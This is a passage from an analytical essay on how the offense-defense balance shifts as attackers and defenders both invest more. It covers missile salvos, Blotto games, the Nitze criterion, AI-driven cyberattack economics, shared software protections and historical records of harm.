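This result depends on counting hits rather than the share of missiles that get through. With two interceptors per missile, that share is 9% at every scale, so an attacker who cared only about the share would gain nothing from a larger salvo. Counting hits makes sense for a single ship, which can survive only a limited number. But if growth also gives the defender ten times as many ships, and the attacker spreads its missiles over all of them, each ship faces the same attack as before.

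Three of the four conditions for offensive-then-defensive scaling hold when a ship defends itself against missiles. An intercepted missile does no damage, the attacker has gaps to exploit because interceptors are inaccurate, and overall success is the total number of hits. The fourth condition, defensive saturation, fails. To saturate, the defender would have to surround the ship with enough interceptors to block every possible path, and the formula would then no longer apply. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this could work even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another. A ship can also store and launch only so many. They conclude that missile defense is probably a case of purely offensive scaling.

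The model assumes that the defender fires all its interceptors at once, but a defender with enough time can fire one at each missile, see which missiles survive, and fire again at those. Suppose there are 100 missiles and each interceptor has a 70% chance of destroying its target. Four rounds take about 142 interceptors on average (100 + 30 + 9 + 2.7) and leave 0.8 expected hits. Firing four at each missile from the start takes 400 and leaves the same number. However many rounds the defender fires, it never needs more than about 1.4 interceptors per missile on average, so ratio-for-success levels off instead of growing forever. This is an illustration, not a result from the literature, and it assumes that the defender has time for as many rounds as it wants. If the missiles are so fast that only two rounds are possible, firing one interceptor per missile in each round still lets 9 of the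 100 through on average.

The model also overstates the defender's chances by assuming that each miss is independent of the others. If the ship's radar can't detect 2 of the 100 missiles, those 2 get through no matter how many interceptors the ship carries.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drone swarms might be different. An interceptor missile gets one chance at one target, but a drone could hover in a fixed region, coordinate closely with other drones, and attack several incoming drones one after another. With enough drones, the defender might saturate the airspace around a target, which would shift the balance toward defense at high levels of investment. They call this plausible but far from certain. They were writing in 2019, when the only military swarms they knew to be in development were not designed to carry munitions, and they considered only drones fighting drones. The saturation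 argument applies less directly if guns or weapons that cover an area do most of the defending.

### One budget, many targets

A defender with several targets has a problem even if its defenses work well at each one. Economists often study this with Colonel Blotto games. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) describes the traditional version, in which two players simultaneously divide fixed resources across a set of battlefields and lose any resources they hold back. In the simplest case, whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. If each side has 6 units and there are three battlefields, a plan of 2, 2 and 2 loses two battlefields to 3, 3 and 0, which in turn loses two to 4, 0 and 2. Any plan the opponent can predict can be beaten, so the players have to be unpredictable.

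In this game, doubling both budgets favors neither player as long as they can divide their forces as finely as they like. Each player can double the amount it sends to every battlefield, and each battlefield then has the same winner as before.

Blotto players usually want to win as many battlefields as they can. In many attacks, though, the defender has to win everywhere because the attacker needs only one win. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hal Varian pointed out in a 2004 essay on the reliability of computer systems that when a system is only as reliable as its least careful participant, adding participants makes it less reliable.

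In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) analyzed a contest on several fronts in which the defender must win every one. They found that if there are many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero, even if it has an advantage at each one, and that the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

In a simple example, winning is worth 1 to each side, and Tullock's ratio form applies at each front, with the defender's spending counted triple. If the defender spends d at a front and the attacker spends a, the defender holds that front with probability 3d / (3d + a). When each side responds as well as it can to the other, both spend the same amount at each front, so the defender holds any one front 75% of the time.

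| Fronts | Chance that the defender holds all of them | Defender's total spending | Defender's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 42% | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 32% | 0.32 | 0 |

A threefold advantage helps the defender only if there are three fronts or fewer. With four, the defender does no better than if it gave up without spending anything. With more than four, fighting every time would cost it more than it could expect to win, so it sometimes surrenders.

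The defender does worse because there are more fronts, not because both sides spend more. If winning were worth 100 to each side instead of 1, both would spend a hundred times as much, and every percentage in the table would be the same.

Models differ on whether an attacker should spread its forces. Under the ratio form, where each side's chance of winning a contest depends on the ratio of the two sides' spending, the attacker does best by attacking every target. If the stronger side always wins each contest, as in an auction, the attacker does best by picking one target at random and attacking only that. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested both versions in the laboratory and found that attackers often struck a single target. If real attackers behave this way, most of what a defender spends protects targets that nobody attacks.

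#### Defenders who have to go first

A government that guards ports and stadiums usually spends its money before a terrorist group decides where to strike. The political scientist Robert Powell studied this case in several papers. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, Powell (2009) found that it always has a very simple solution, unlike many games in which both sides choose at once. The defender should assume that the attacker will strike wherever it expects to do the most damage. The defender should therefore protect the most attractive site until it is no more attractive than the next one, then protect both, and so on until the budget runs out.

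A hypothetical defender has a port worth 100, a stadium worth 60 and a warehouse worth 20. The attacker has a force of 1, the defender has a budget of 4, and the ratio form applies at each site. The defender should spend 2.75 on the port, 1.25 on the stadium and nothing on the warehouse. An attack would then do expected damage of 26.7 at either the port or the stadium and 20 at the warehouse. Moving money to the warehouse would only make the port or the stadium a better target.

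The next table shows what happens as both sides grow. Rows with more sites have more of each kind, so six sites means two ports, two stadiums and two warehouses. The attacker still strikes one site with its whole force.

| Attacker's force | Defender's budget | Sites | Expected damage from the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 40 |
| 10 | 40 | 3 | 26.7 |
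| 10 | 40 | 30 | 71.4 |

More investment by both sides makes no difference if the number of sites stays fixed. But if the number of sites grows as fast as the budgets, the attacker gains, because the defender's extra money goes to the extra sites while the attacker can concentrate all of its extra force on one. By the last row, the defender can no longer afford to protect any stadiums and spends 4 on each port, while the attacker has a force of 10.

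Having to defend every target puts the defender at a disadvantage at every level of spending, but that disadvantage keeps growing as both sides spend more only if the number of targets also grows or the defender can't fully protect each one. If the number of targets is fixed and each can be fully protected, a defender that spends enough eventually protects them all, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model. Even when full protection is impossible, attackers don't necessarily gain. In the example with three sites, the defender never makes any site completely safe, yet the balance stays the same. In the salvo model, attackers gain because each additional missile is another chance to hit the same ship.

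Targets can multiply because a growing economy builds more of them, or because an attacker finds new places to fight. Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, study a version of the Blotto game in which the players can add battlefields before they divide their forces. A weaker player has reason to add them, since each new battlefield forces its opponent to spread out.

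In Powell's (2007) *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, the defender can avoid having to protect each site separately by spending on border defense or intelligence, which protect every site at once if they succeed. But a defender that does protect sites individually may face a dilemma if it knows which ones are weak and the attacker doesn't. In Powell's (2007) *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may also reveal that the site is weak.

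### The Nitze criterion

American officials faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research program on defenses against Soviet ballistic missiles. On February 20, 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave a speech in Philadelphia about the administration's strategy. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that he hoped for a transition to a world with far fewer nuclear weapons, in which non-nuclear defenses would do more to deter war.

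That hope depended on the Soviet Union not simply building more missiles. According to *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022), Nitze said that a defense had to be effective, able to survive an attack, and "cost effective at the margin". The last condition meant that adding defense had to be cheap enough that the other side had no incentive to add offense. Otherwise, the defense could encourage the buildup it was supposed to replace. Analysts often express this condition as a cost-exchange ratio, which compares what the defender pays to counter an additional attack with what that attack costs.

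In the salvo model, whether a defense meets Nitze's criterion can depend on scale. In the hypothetical example, a defender who wants to keep hits at 0.9 needs about 2.9 more interceptors when the attacker goes from 10 missiles to 11, 4.7 more when it goes from 100 to 101, and 6.7 more when it goes from 1,000 to 1,001. To meet the criterion, an interceptor would have to cost less than 35% as much as a missile in the first case and less than 15% as much in the last. A defense could therefore meet the criterion when it is small and fail once the attacker responds. A defender with time to fire in many rounds would need only about 1.4 interceptors for each additional missile at any scale.

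Estimates of the real ratio for SDI varied widely. A Soviet source claimed that effective countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as the American system. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* cited this as an extreme example and argued that most countermeasures would be more expensive, and probably less effective, than SDI's critics said. Both estimates came from parties to the dispute and concerned a system that did not yet exist. According to Costlow, Nitze thought American technology could not meet the criterion at the time, though he believed a breakthrough was possible and would be useful in negotiations.

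Costlow, a former Pentagon official, thinks the criterion has had far too much influence. He points out that the United States doesn't apply it to other weapons. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it would surely cost much less. He also argues that the value of what a defense protects matters more than the price of the missiles. If the United States intercepted ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities, nobody would complain that the interceptors cost more than the warheads.

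These arguments show that a defense can be worth buying even if it fails the test, but they don't fully answer Nitze's concern. If an opponent can build ten more missiles for less than it costs to stop them, it can leave the cities as exposed as before. Costlow has a better objection, which is that the criterion assumes the opponent can and will pay for more missiles. A poor country may be unable to do so whatever the cost ratio, and a defender with ten times its opponent's budget can afford to spend five times as much to stop each missile as the opponent spends to build it. Costlow adds that if an attacker must launch more than 200 missiles to get through, its attack risks looking like the start of a full nuclear strike. A defense could therefore deter small, coercive attacks even if it would lose a long arms race.

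A defender can also change the ratio by protecting only some of its targets. It can protect the most valuable ones, as in the example with the port and the warehouse, or it can protect a subset and keep the choice secret. Suppose a country has 100 missile silos and needs any 20 of them to survive an attack so that it can retaliate. For simplicity, suppose also that one warhead destroys an undefended silo and one interceptor always stops one warhead. If the country secretly assigns 20 interceptors to 20 silos, an attacker that fires 100 warheads, one at each silo, leaves those 20 standing. To destroy them all, the attacker needs 100 more warheads, because it doesn't know which silos have interceptors and must send a second warhead to every one.

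With secrecy, the attacker rather than the defender has to spread its forces over every target. But this works only if the targets are interchangeable and the defender can accept losing most of them. A country with 100 silos can accept losing 80 if the other 20 deter an attack, but it can't accept losing most of its cities.

### AI agents and the cost of one more target

The latest version of the argument is about hacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders have long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. Writing an exploit takes expertise and time, and much of the work is the same whether the software has a hundred users or a hundred million. Attackers have therefore concentrated on valuable targets and widely used software, or used generic tools that work only against known flaws. Obscure systems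 were often safe because attackers didn't think them worth the effort.

Zhuo and colleagues think that AI agents remove this protection, because agents can adapt to each system and probe thousands of them "at almost no additional cost". Even an agent that isn't very good at this can be useful to an attacker who wants to make as much money as possible from many victims and doesn't care which ones pay.

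In a hypothetical example, a human team spends $5,000 on each attack and succeeds half the time, so it breaks even only if each success is worth at least $10,000. An agent that spends $20 on each attack and succeeds 1% of the time breaks even at $2,000 per success. If 1,000 small businesses are each worth $5,000 to an attacker, the human team would lose money by attacking them. The agent could attack all of them for $20,000 and expect ten successes worth a total of $50,000, even though each of its attacks is much less likely to succeed.

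Low scores on tests of hacking ability therefore don't refute the argument. Zhuo and colleagues list a best result of 12.5% on CVE-bench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, and newer AI models are considerably more capable than the ones they cover. But their paper argues a position and does not measure how many neglected systems attackers have begun to target.

This argument relies on one of the two conditions for offensive scaling, that targets multiply. The number of systems worth attacking can grow even if the total number of systems doesn't. The newly exposed systems are often poorly defended because their owners had little reason to worry before. The argument doesn't rule out saturation, since a dentist's appointment system, for example, has a limited number of weak points that someone could fix.

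The attackers' gain may therefore be a one-time expansion. Once every system is worth attacking, even cheaper agents can't add more targets unless the number of systems also grows, which could happen. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that if AI speeds up software development, attackers will have more targets to choose from and defenders will have more code to protect.

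Lohn also gives several reasons to doubt that agents will help attackers as much as the simple arithmetic suggests. One is that even before AI agents, attacking many targets took little effort, thanks to worms, mass phishing and internet-wide scans for vulnerable machines. Agents add the ability to tailor an attack to each victim, which matters most for systems that generic attacks can't break into.

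AI can also help the owners of neglected systems. If expert-level AI becomes widely available, every organization could configure its defenses as well as the best-protected large companies do. Lohn suggests that small organizations might become harder targets than large ones, because they have a smaller attack surface. This depends largely on whether those owners use the tools. If attackers adopt AI and a dentist's office doesn't, the attackers gain because they have invested more relative to the defender, not because both sides have invested more.

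Each attempt also carries a risk for the attacker, because a failed attack can reveal methods and servers that help defenders trace it and shut it down. An agent's thousandth attempt may add almost nothing to computing costs but could still expose the whole operation. This risk depends on how often victims notice and report failed attacks, and small organizations are probably the least likely to do either.

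Lohn describes how even a weak attacker could beat a strong defender. Suppose a defensive agent finds and blocks a million ways of attacking a system, while a weaker offensive agent finds only a thousand. The attacker can get in if just one of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. If the defender has blocked 99.9% of the methods the attacker might find, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it has blocked all thousand is only about 37%. But if the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker can't get in, so the outcome depends on how much their findings overlap, as it does in the search for zero-days.

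Cheap attacks may also change how defenders affect each other. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* considers several defenders, each protecting their own targets against a single attacker who strikes the least protected one. When one defender invests heavily, an attacker with a limited budget is more likely to attack somebody else, so defenders tend to spend too much on security to avoid being the easiest target. If agents make one more attack nearly free, the attacker has less need to choose between targets. Being better protected than one's neighbors would then offer less safety, and only defenses that stop the attack would help.

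Many attacks have to get past several defenses, such as a firewall, antivirus software and a system that looks for unusual behavior. If each defense stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, three defenses let through one attack in a thousand. A company that faces 1,000 attacks can then expect one intrusion. If agents raise the number of attacks to 10,000, it can expect ten intrusions, or one if it adds a fourth defense that is equally effective.

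The arithmetic is the same as in the salvo model, but an interceptor can be used only once, so a larger salvo requires more interceptors for every missile. A firewall that stops one attack is still there for the next, so the company has to add only one layer each time the number of attacks grows tenfold. That makes it much easier for one defender to keep up, as long as the layers fail independently, but a stolen administrator password might get an attacker past all four.

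## The view that defenders gain from protections built once and used everywhere

Some protections work for everyone who adopts them, whereas a firewall can stop many attacks but protects only the company that owns it. A fix for a flaw in a widely used program takes the same effort to write however many people use the program. Unlike the defender of the port and the stadium, defenders who can share such protections don't have to split their budget between targets. Even if growth creates more targets, it also adds people who can share the cost of protecting them.

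### Fixed costs and per-target costs

Suppose a protection costs F to create and v to install at each target. If n targets use it, the average cost per target is:

F/n + v

In a made-up example, a team spends $10 million on hardening a software library, which means removing weaknesses from a package of ready-made code that other programs use before anyone exploits them. Each user then spends $40 on testing and installing the new version. With 1,000 users, the average cost per user is $10,040. With a million users it is $50, and with 100 million it is $40.10, nearly all of which is for testing and installation.

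Cheap AI lowers F, because AI models can do much of the work of finding and fixing flaws. For the library with a million users, this saves at most $10 of the $50 average cost per user. Further savings have to come from installation, which also takes time that attackers can use. Less popular software has more to gain. If F falls to $100,000, the average cost for a library with 1,000 users falls from $10,040 to $140, and hardening it may become worthwhile for the first time.

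Some defenses have no fixed cost to spread over more uses. In the model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm has to buy security for each unit of AI that it deploys. The best amount per unit is √(λθ) − 1, where λ is the size of the loss from a breach and θ is the capability of the AI. If λθ is 4, the firm should buy one unit of defense for each unit of AI, and if λθ is 9, it should buy two. A firm that deploys ten times as much AI needs ten times as much defense, so its defense cost per unit of AI doesn't fall as it grows.

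### Protections that many users can share

#### Shared code

Most companies depend heavily on open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. Some programmers now suggest that companies avoid relying on strangers by replacing open-source libraries with code that an AI agent writes specifically for them. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argues against this. If all the companies that rely on a library spend some AI tokens on securing it, the library will probably be safer than code that any one of them could afford to secure alone. Breunig starts from the disputed claim that security is a spending race, but users save money by sharing a fixed cost even if that claim is false.

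Organizations that spend little on security benefit too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that when leading companies use AI to patch the software they sell, their less careful customers become safer once those patches arrive. The customers still have to pay for changes to their own systems.

#### Memory-safe languages

A patch usually removes one flaw, but a better programming language can remove a whole class of them. In the C language, a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite memory that the program should never touch. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a project to convert C code to Rust. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funds it in the hope of eliminating these flaws. The report also suggests that AI could convert old code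 efficiently.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* allows for repairs that protect against a family of related attacks, but its guarantees hold only if later changes don't undo the protection. A memory-safe language fits this condition well because it checks the code again each time a programmer changes it. It doesn't protect against stolen passwords, though, and programmers still have to translate and test each old program separately. A program's users share the fixed cost of translating it.

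#### Spam filters and cloud providers

Some defenses improve because many people use them, and this pooling can put a ceiling on what a larger attack achieves. Suppose an email provider blocks a message after ten people report it, and one recipient in 10,000 sends a report. The provider will block the message after about 100,000 deliveries, whether the spammer sends a million copies or 100 million. A company that filters email only for its own 1,000 employees would expect 0.1 reports, so it would probably never block the message.

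The ceiling depends on repetition across messages. If an AI model writes a different message for each recipient, the provider has no repeated text to block and has to look for something else the messages share, such as the servers that send them or the website they link to.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing to many customers, can pool information in the same way. If a provider sees an attacker's server trying to break into one customer's systems, it can block that server for all its customers. It can also install some fixes itself, which lowers v and spreads F.

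#### Defenses against disease

A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen, but some public-health measures work against many, including previously unknown ones, so they can be reused across threats as well as across people. The *International AI Safety Report* lists contact tracing, quarantine and early detection networks among the ways to limit the harm from a biological attack.

Early detection fits the cost argument best. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and looking for fragments that are spreading roughly exponentially. This method looks for growth rather than a known pathogen, so it doesn't need to be redesigned for each new disease. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that computer models could help design sampling networks that detect outbreaks sooner. It also warns about biased samples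 and uneven coverage, since there is no early warning from a region that nobody samples.

Other measures don't depend on the pathogen but still have large costs per target. Contact tracers work through one case at a time, and each building needs its own ventilation. Even reusable protections can leave the attacker ahead. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, which suggests that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report also finds little concrete evidence about how well measures of this kind work against threats that involve AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likewise sees an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology, but *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance* quotes him as saying that future technology could conceivably shift the balance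 toward defense.

### The Adversarial Discount model

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models two problems that could cancel the defender's savings. Attackers learn to get around defenses, and the defender has more and more places to watch. The chance of a breach in one place is:

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, and d is the defender's investment in AI. The attacker's investment, a, raises h, the strength of the attack, which starts at 1. It also lowers δ, the value of each unit of defensive AI, because attackers adapt to the defenses they meet. For example, if the defender is good at detecting intrusions, attackers work on evasion, and if it is good at sorting through alerts, they flood it with alerts. Bono calls this loss of value the adversarial discount. The defender's signal, s, is how much of what happens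 on its systems it can observe and act on.

Bono doesn't give numbers for a real conflict, so the numbers in the next table are illustrative. In it, q₀ is 20%, s is 1, attack strength grows as √(1 + a), and the value of defense falls as 1 / (1 + a/2). Both sides invest the same amount.

| Investment by each side | Strength of the attack | Value of each unit of defense | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
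| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 18.5% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.17 | 24% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.02 | 46% |

Under these assumptions, defenders gain a little at first and attackers gain later, the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. A hundred units of defense worth 0.02 each add up to only about 2, so total defense almost stops growing while the attack keeps getting stronger. If attack strength had a ceiling, the chance of a breach would level off instead. The two sides might also never invest this much. Bono shows that, under certain conditions on costs and how quickly the discount deepens, their investments settle at a single steady level wherever they start.

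#### More places to watch

Bono then gives the defender N separate areas to protect, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. (Bono calls each area an attack surface.) In the basic case, the defender's staff can handle a fixed number of alerts, so each area gets only 1/N of their attention. Pooling signals across areas can make up for this. For example, a suspicious email and an odd login may each look harmless, but together they suggest that someone has stolen an employee's password. If γ is the share of each area's signal that is useful in the others, the effective signal in each area is:

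(s/N) × (1 + γ(N − 1))

With no pooling (γ = 0) this is s/N, and with full pooling (γ = 1) it is s, as if the defender had only one area to protect.

To see who benefits, Bono divides the increase in breach risk from the attacker's next unit of investment by the decrease from the defender's next unit. When this "arms race ratio" is above 1, the attacker's unit has the larger effect. The table gives the ratio at the point where neither side has invested, under the same assumptions as before.

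| Areas | No pooling | One-fifth of each signal useful elsewhere | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Without pooling, the attacker's advantage grows in proportion to the number of areas, but full pooling removes this effect. Partial pooling limits the attacker's gain, since the ratio never exceeds 1/γ times its value for one area. With full pooling, the defender can even gain from having more areas to watch if software handles the alerts and its capacity grows with the number of areas. For example, when capacity grows with the square root of that number, the ratio for 100 areas falls to 0.05.

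Even with full pooling, total risk increases with the number of areas, because the attacker needs to get into only one. Pooling cancels the attacker's gain only in that defensive investment keeps its relative effect.

The result also assumes that all areas are alike and that the amount of pooling is given and free, although connecting security systems costs money. The ratios in the second table apply before anyone has invested, when the adversarial discount hasn't taken effect. Pooling does not remove the discount, so a defender with full pooling still faces the problem in the first table as both sides invest more.

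Pooling also helps only if an attack leaves traces in more than one area. Bono expects attackers to respond to good pooling by switching to simpler attacks on a single area, which are less powerful but harder to spot. A government that badly wants to get into a particular system would probably switch tactics rather than give up. Pooling can't prevent attacks like the 2020 SolarWinds hack, in which hackers hid malicious code in a software company's update and customers installed it. Pooled signals can only help detect what the attackers do next.

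### Exploits are reusable too

Attackers can also spread the cost of an exploit over many targets, which is why they have long concentrated on widely used software. Breunig acknowledges that they will spend more on attacking a popular package. If every company wrote its own code, an attacker would have to find new flaws in each company's code.

The reply is that sharing also combines the defenders' efforts. It turns many small contests into one large one, so its effect depends on how the offense-defense balance changes as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for zero-days can illustrate this. Suppose each firm's program has ten vulnerabilities, and each firm and the attackers who target it both put a search effort of 1 into that program. If several firms share one program, each side's efforts add up, and each zero-day works against every firm. The table counts a zero-day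 once for each firm it can be used against.

| Firms | Zero-days in the shared program | Total openings if the firms share | Total openings if each has its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Sharing makes the firms less safe until there are nine of them, and then it makes them much safer. The reply is therefore convincing for software where the combined effort is enough to find nearly all the flaws, but much weaker for a library that many companies use and few people check.

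AI may also reduce the benefits of having your own code. Suppose AI makes the attackers five times as productive but the firms don't adopt it. The attackers can then expect to find 4.5 zero-days in each separate program, or 45 across ten firms. In the shared program, ten firms with an effort of 1 each have already found all ten vulnerabilities, so the attackers' extra productivity gains them nothing. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the supply of vulnerabilities is fixed, which is disputed.

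### Shared systems fail together

Even if sharing reduces the average damage, it can make the worst case much worse. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run separate systems, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year. About 20 will fail each year, mostly at different times, and patients can go elsewhere. If all the hospitals move to one shared system with a 1% chance of failing, the average falls to 10 a year, but only because there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 fail at once.

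A widely used protection can itself cause widespread failures. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Attackers can also target the people who distribute shared code. Hall, in *Squeezing the Balloon*, compares a maintainer's publishing credentials to the master key of a warehouse, because whoever steals them can send thousands of users malicious software disguised as an update. Most of these maintainers are unpaid volunteers who work from their own laptops.

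Willison (2024) quotes a developer who argues that security engineers are scarce, so they should work where they can protect the most users, which in practice means on large, established services. Maintaining ten alternatives would divide the same engineers among ten projects.

Variety among software versions may also protect less than it seems to. In *Can Chainguard Save Open Source Software From Mythos*, Lorenc, of the software security company Chainguard, warns of a future in which every major cloud provider maintains and patches its own version of critical libraries. These versions would share many flaws because they descend from the same code. One exploit might work against several of them, while defenders would have to write and test a fix for each.

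Organizations can keep shared software and still limit how much fails at once. If a company releases an update to 1% of its users first, a faulty update can break machines only for that 1%, though the other users wait longer for any fixes it contains. The *International AI Safety Report* also lists dividing networks into isolated sections and keeping backups offline, so that an organization can rebuild its systems after an attack. These measures mostly have to be paid for separately at each target, so a defender that relies on shared protections will probably spend some of the savings on them.

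### Who pays for protection that everyone uses

Hardening the library in the earlier example costs $10 million. If hardening would save each of its million users $60 in expected losses, and installation costs each user $40, then each would gain $20. Together they would gain $20 million, twice the cost of the work. But no ordinary user will spend $10 million to gain $20, and even a company that runs 100,000 of the installations would gain only $2 million. Six companies of that size could split the cost and come out ahead, though each would prefer that the others paid.

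The *International AI Safety Report* argues that people underinvest in protecting society from AI risks partly because the benefits go to everybody. Bono makes the same argument about pooling information across companies, and expects companies to spend too little on it while spending too much on private defenses to avoid being the easiest target. This argument is plausible, but Bono bases it on general reasoning about public goods, not on solving a model with several defenders.

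Underfunding also worsens the problem of reusable exploits. If only five of the ten firms in the earlier example contribute to searching the shared program, the defenders find five of its ten vulnerabilities. The attackers find all ten, which leaves five zero-days that work against every firm. That makes 50 openings, compared with nine if the firms had never shared a program.

Real open-source projects do seem to be short of people. IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026) reports that, according to Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux operating system, the 500 most-used projects usually have one to five developers each. Their work is also growing. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, now receives roughly 70 security reports and enquiries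 a month, up from about nine. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 that researchers using the same AI tools were flooding its security mailing list with reports of the same vulnerabilities.

Large users and governments have started to respond. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Spread evenly over the more than 1,300 projects the foundation supports, that would be less than $10,000 each. According to Help Net Security's *Big tech companies step in to support the open source security ecosystem* (2026), Kroah-Hartman said that grants alone would not solve the problem. Alpha-Omega, which helps manage the money, describes in *SEIRs* a program that puts security engineers inside open-source communities to check reports and help write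 fixes.

Poireault counts at least five other industry projects announced within about two months in 2026. The American government launched Gold Eagle, a program to receive vulnerability reports and coordinate repairs. Chainguard's *The hardest fork* proposes a funded "maintainer of last resort" to take over projects whose maintainers can't or won't fix them. Chainguard sells secure versions of open-source software and would benefit from more spending on it. The *International AI Safety Report* lists other tools for governments, including tax credits, public procurement and legal liability. These efforts show that the largest users will pay for some shared protection, but most are too new to show whether those users will pay for enough.

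AI could shrink the funding problem by lowering F. If hardening the library cost $1 million instead of $10 million, a company with 100,000 installations would gain enough to pay for it alone. So far, though, AI has mainly lowered the cost of finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found the data hard to interpret and criticized the company for withholding details. But Chainguard's head of security also reported this bottleneck, telling Poireault that banks had approached the company because they had used advanced AI models to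 find vulnerabilities that they weren't equipped to fix.

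## The view that scale mostly cancels out

The arguments so far mostly predict that attack gets easier or harder as both sides invest more. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, thinks history gives such predictions little support. Attackers and defenders have both become far more capable, yet the harm that attackers do has shown no matching trend. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to change the balance has the burden of proof, though he allows that AI might cross some threshold that earlier technologies did not.

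### Three records of harm

| Field | Growth in capability | Harm over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| War | From swords and horses in 1640 to tanks and airstrikes in 1940 | Deaths per person vary widely from year to year, with almost no trend from 1400 to 2013 |
| Computing | The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s | Attacks continue but don't endanger a large share of the internet economy |
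| Biology | The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold | No noticeable change in the frequency or damage of biological attacks |

Only the war series covers harm over centuries. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) explains where such figures come from. The political scientist Peter Brecke collected estimates for conflicts that killed at least 32 people in a year, including civilians and people who died of disease or hunger. Where he found no estimate, Our World in Data enters 32 deaths. His record is least complete for the distant past and for places outside Europe. The early death rates are therefore probably too low, and the true trend may be downward.

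For computing, Tabarrok relies on spending data because he has no count of damage. American military spending on cybersecurity grew about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy but about as fast as its online part. If that pattern holds generally, defenders have been spending a steady share of the value of what they protect and getting roughly steady safety. But the American military is only one buyer, and it doesn't protect most of the internet.

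The biology series is the weakest because sequencing only reads DNA, and an attacker also has to make a pathogen and spread it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* adds that sequencing had been affordable for only about eight years. Before that, a fall in price from a thousand times too high to a hundred times too high made no difference to a terrorist.

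### Why the two sides might keep pace

The ratio form, in which only relative spending matters, would explain a stable balance if the two sides' capabilities grew equally, but it doesn't explain why they would grow equally.

Tabarrok's tentative answer is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to secure their own computers. If a technology makes invasion easier, each state gains as an attacker and loses as a defender, so the balance of power between them may hardly change.

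Wei Dai and David Manheim, replying to Tabarrok, point out that this explanation doesn't cover a person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease, because that person has nothing to defend. Manheim adds that if Tabarrok is right about why the past was stable, we should worry more about biological weapons, because his explanation doesn't apply to them.

A different argument is that when one side gains an edge, the other has an incentive to spend more. Suppose a new $100,000 drone can wreck a $1 billion refinery, and $20 million of guns and netting would stop it. The owner would spend the $20 million rather than lose the refinery. The more valuable the target, the more kinds of defense are worth buying. Another LessWrong commenter similarly argues that if cyberattacks became far more powerful, people would spend more time reducing errors in their code.

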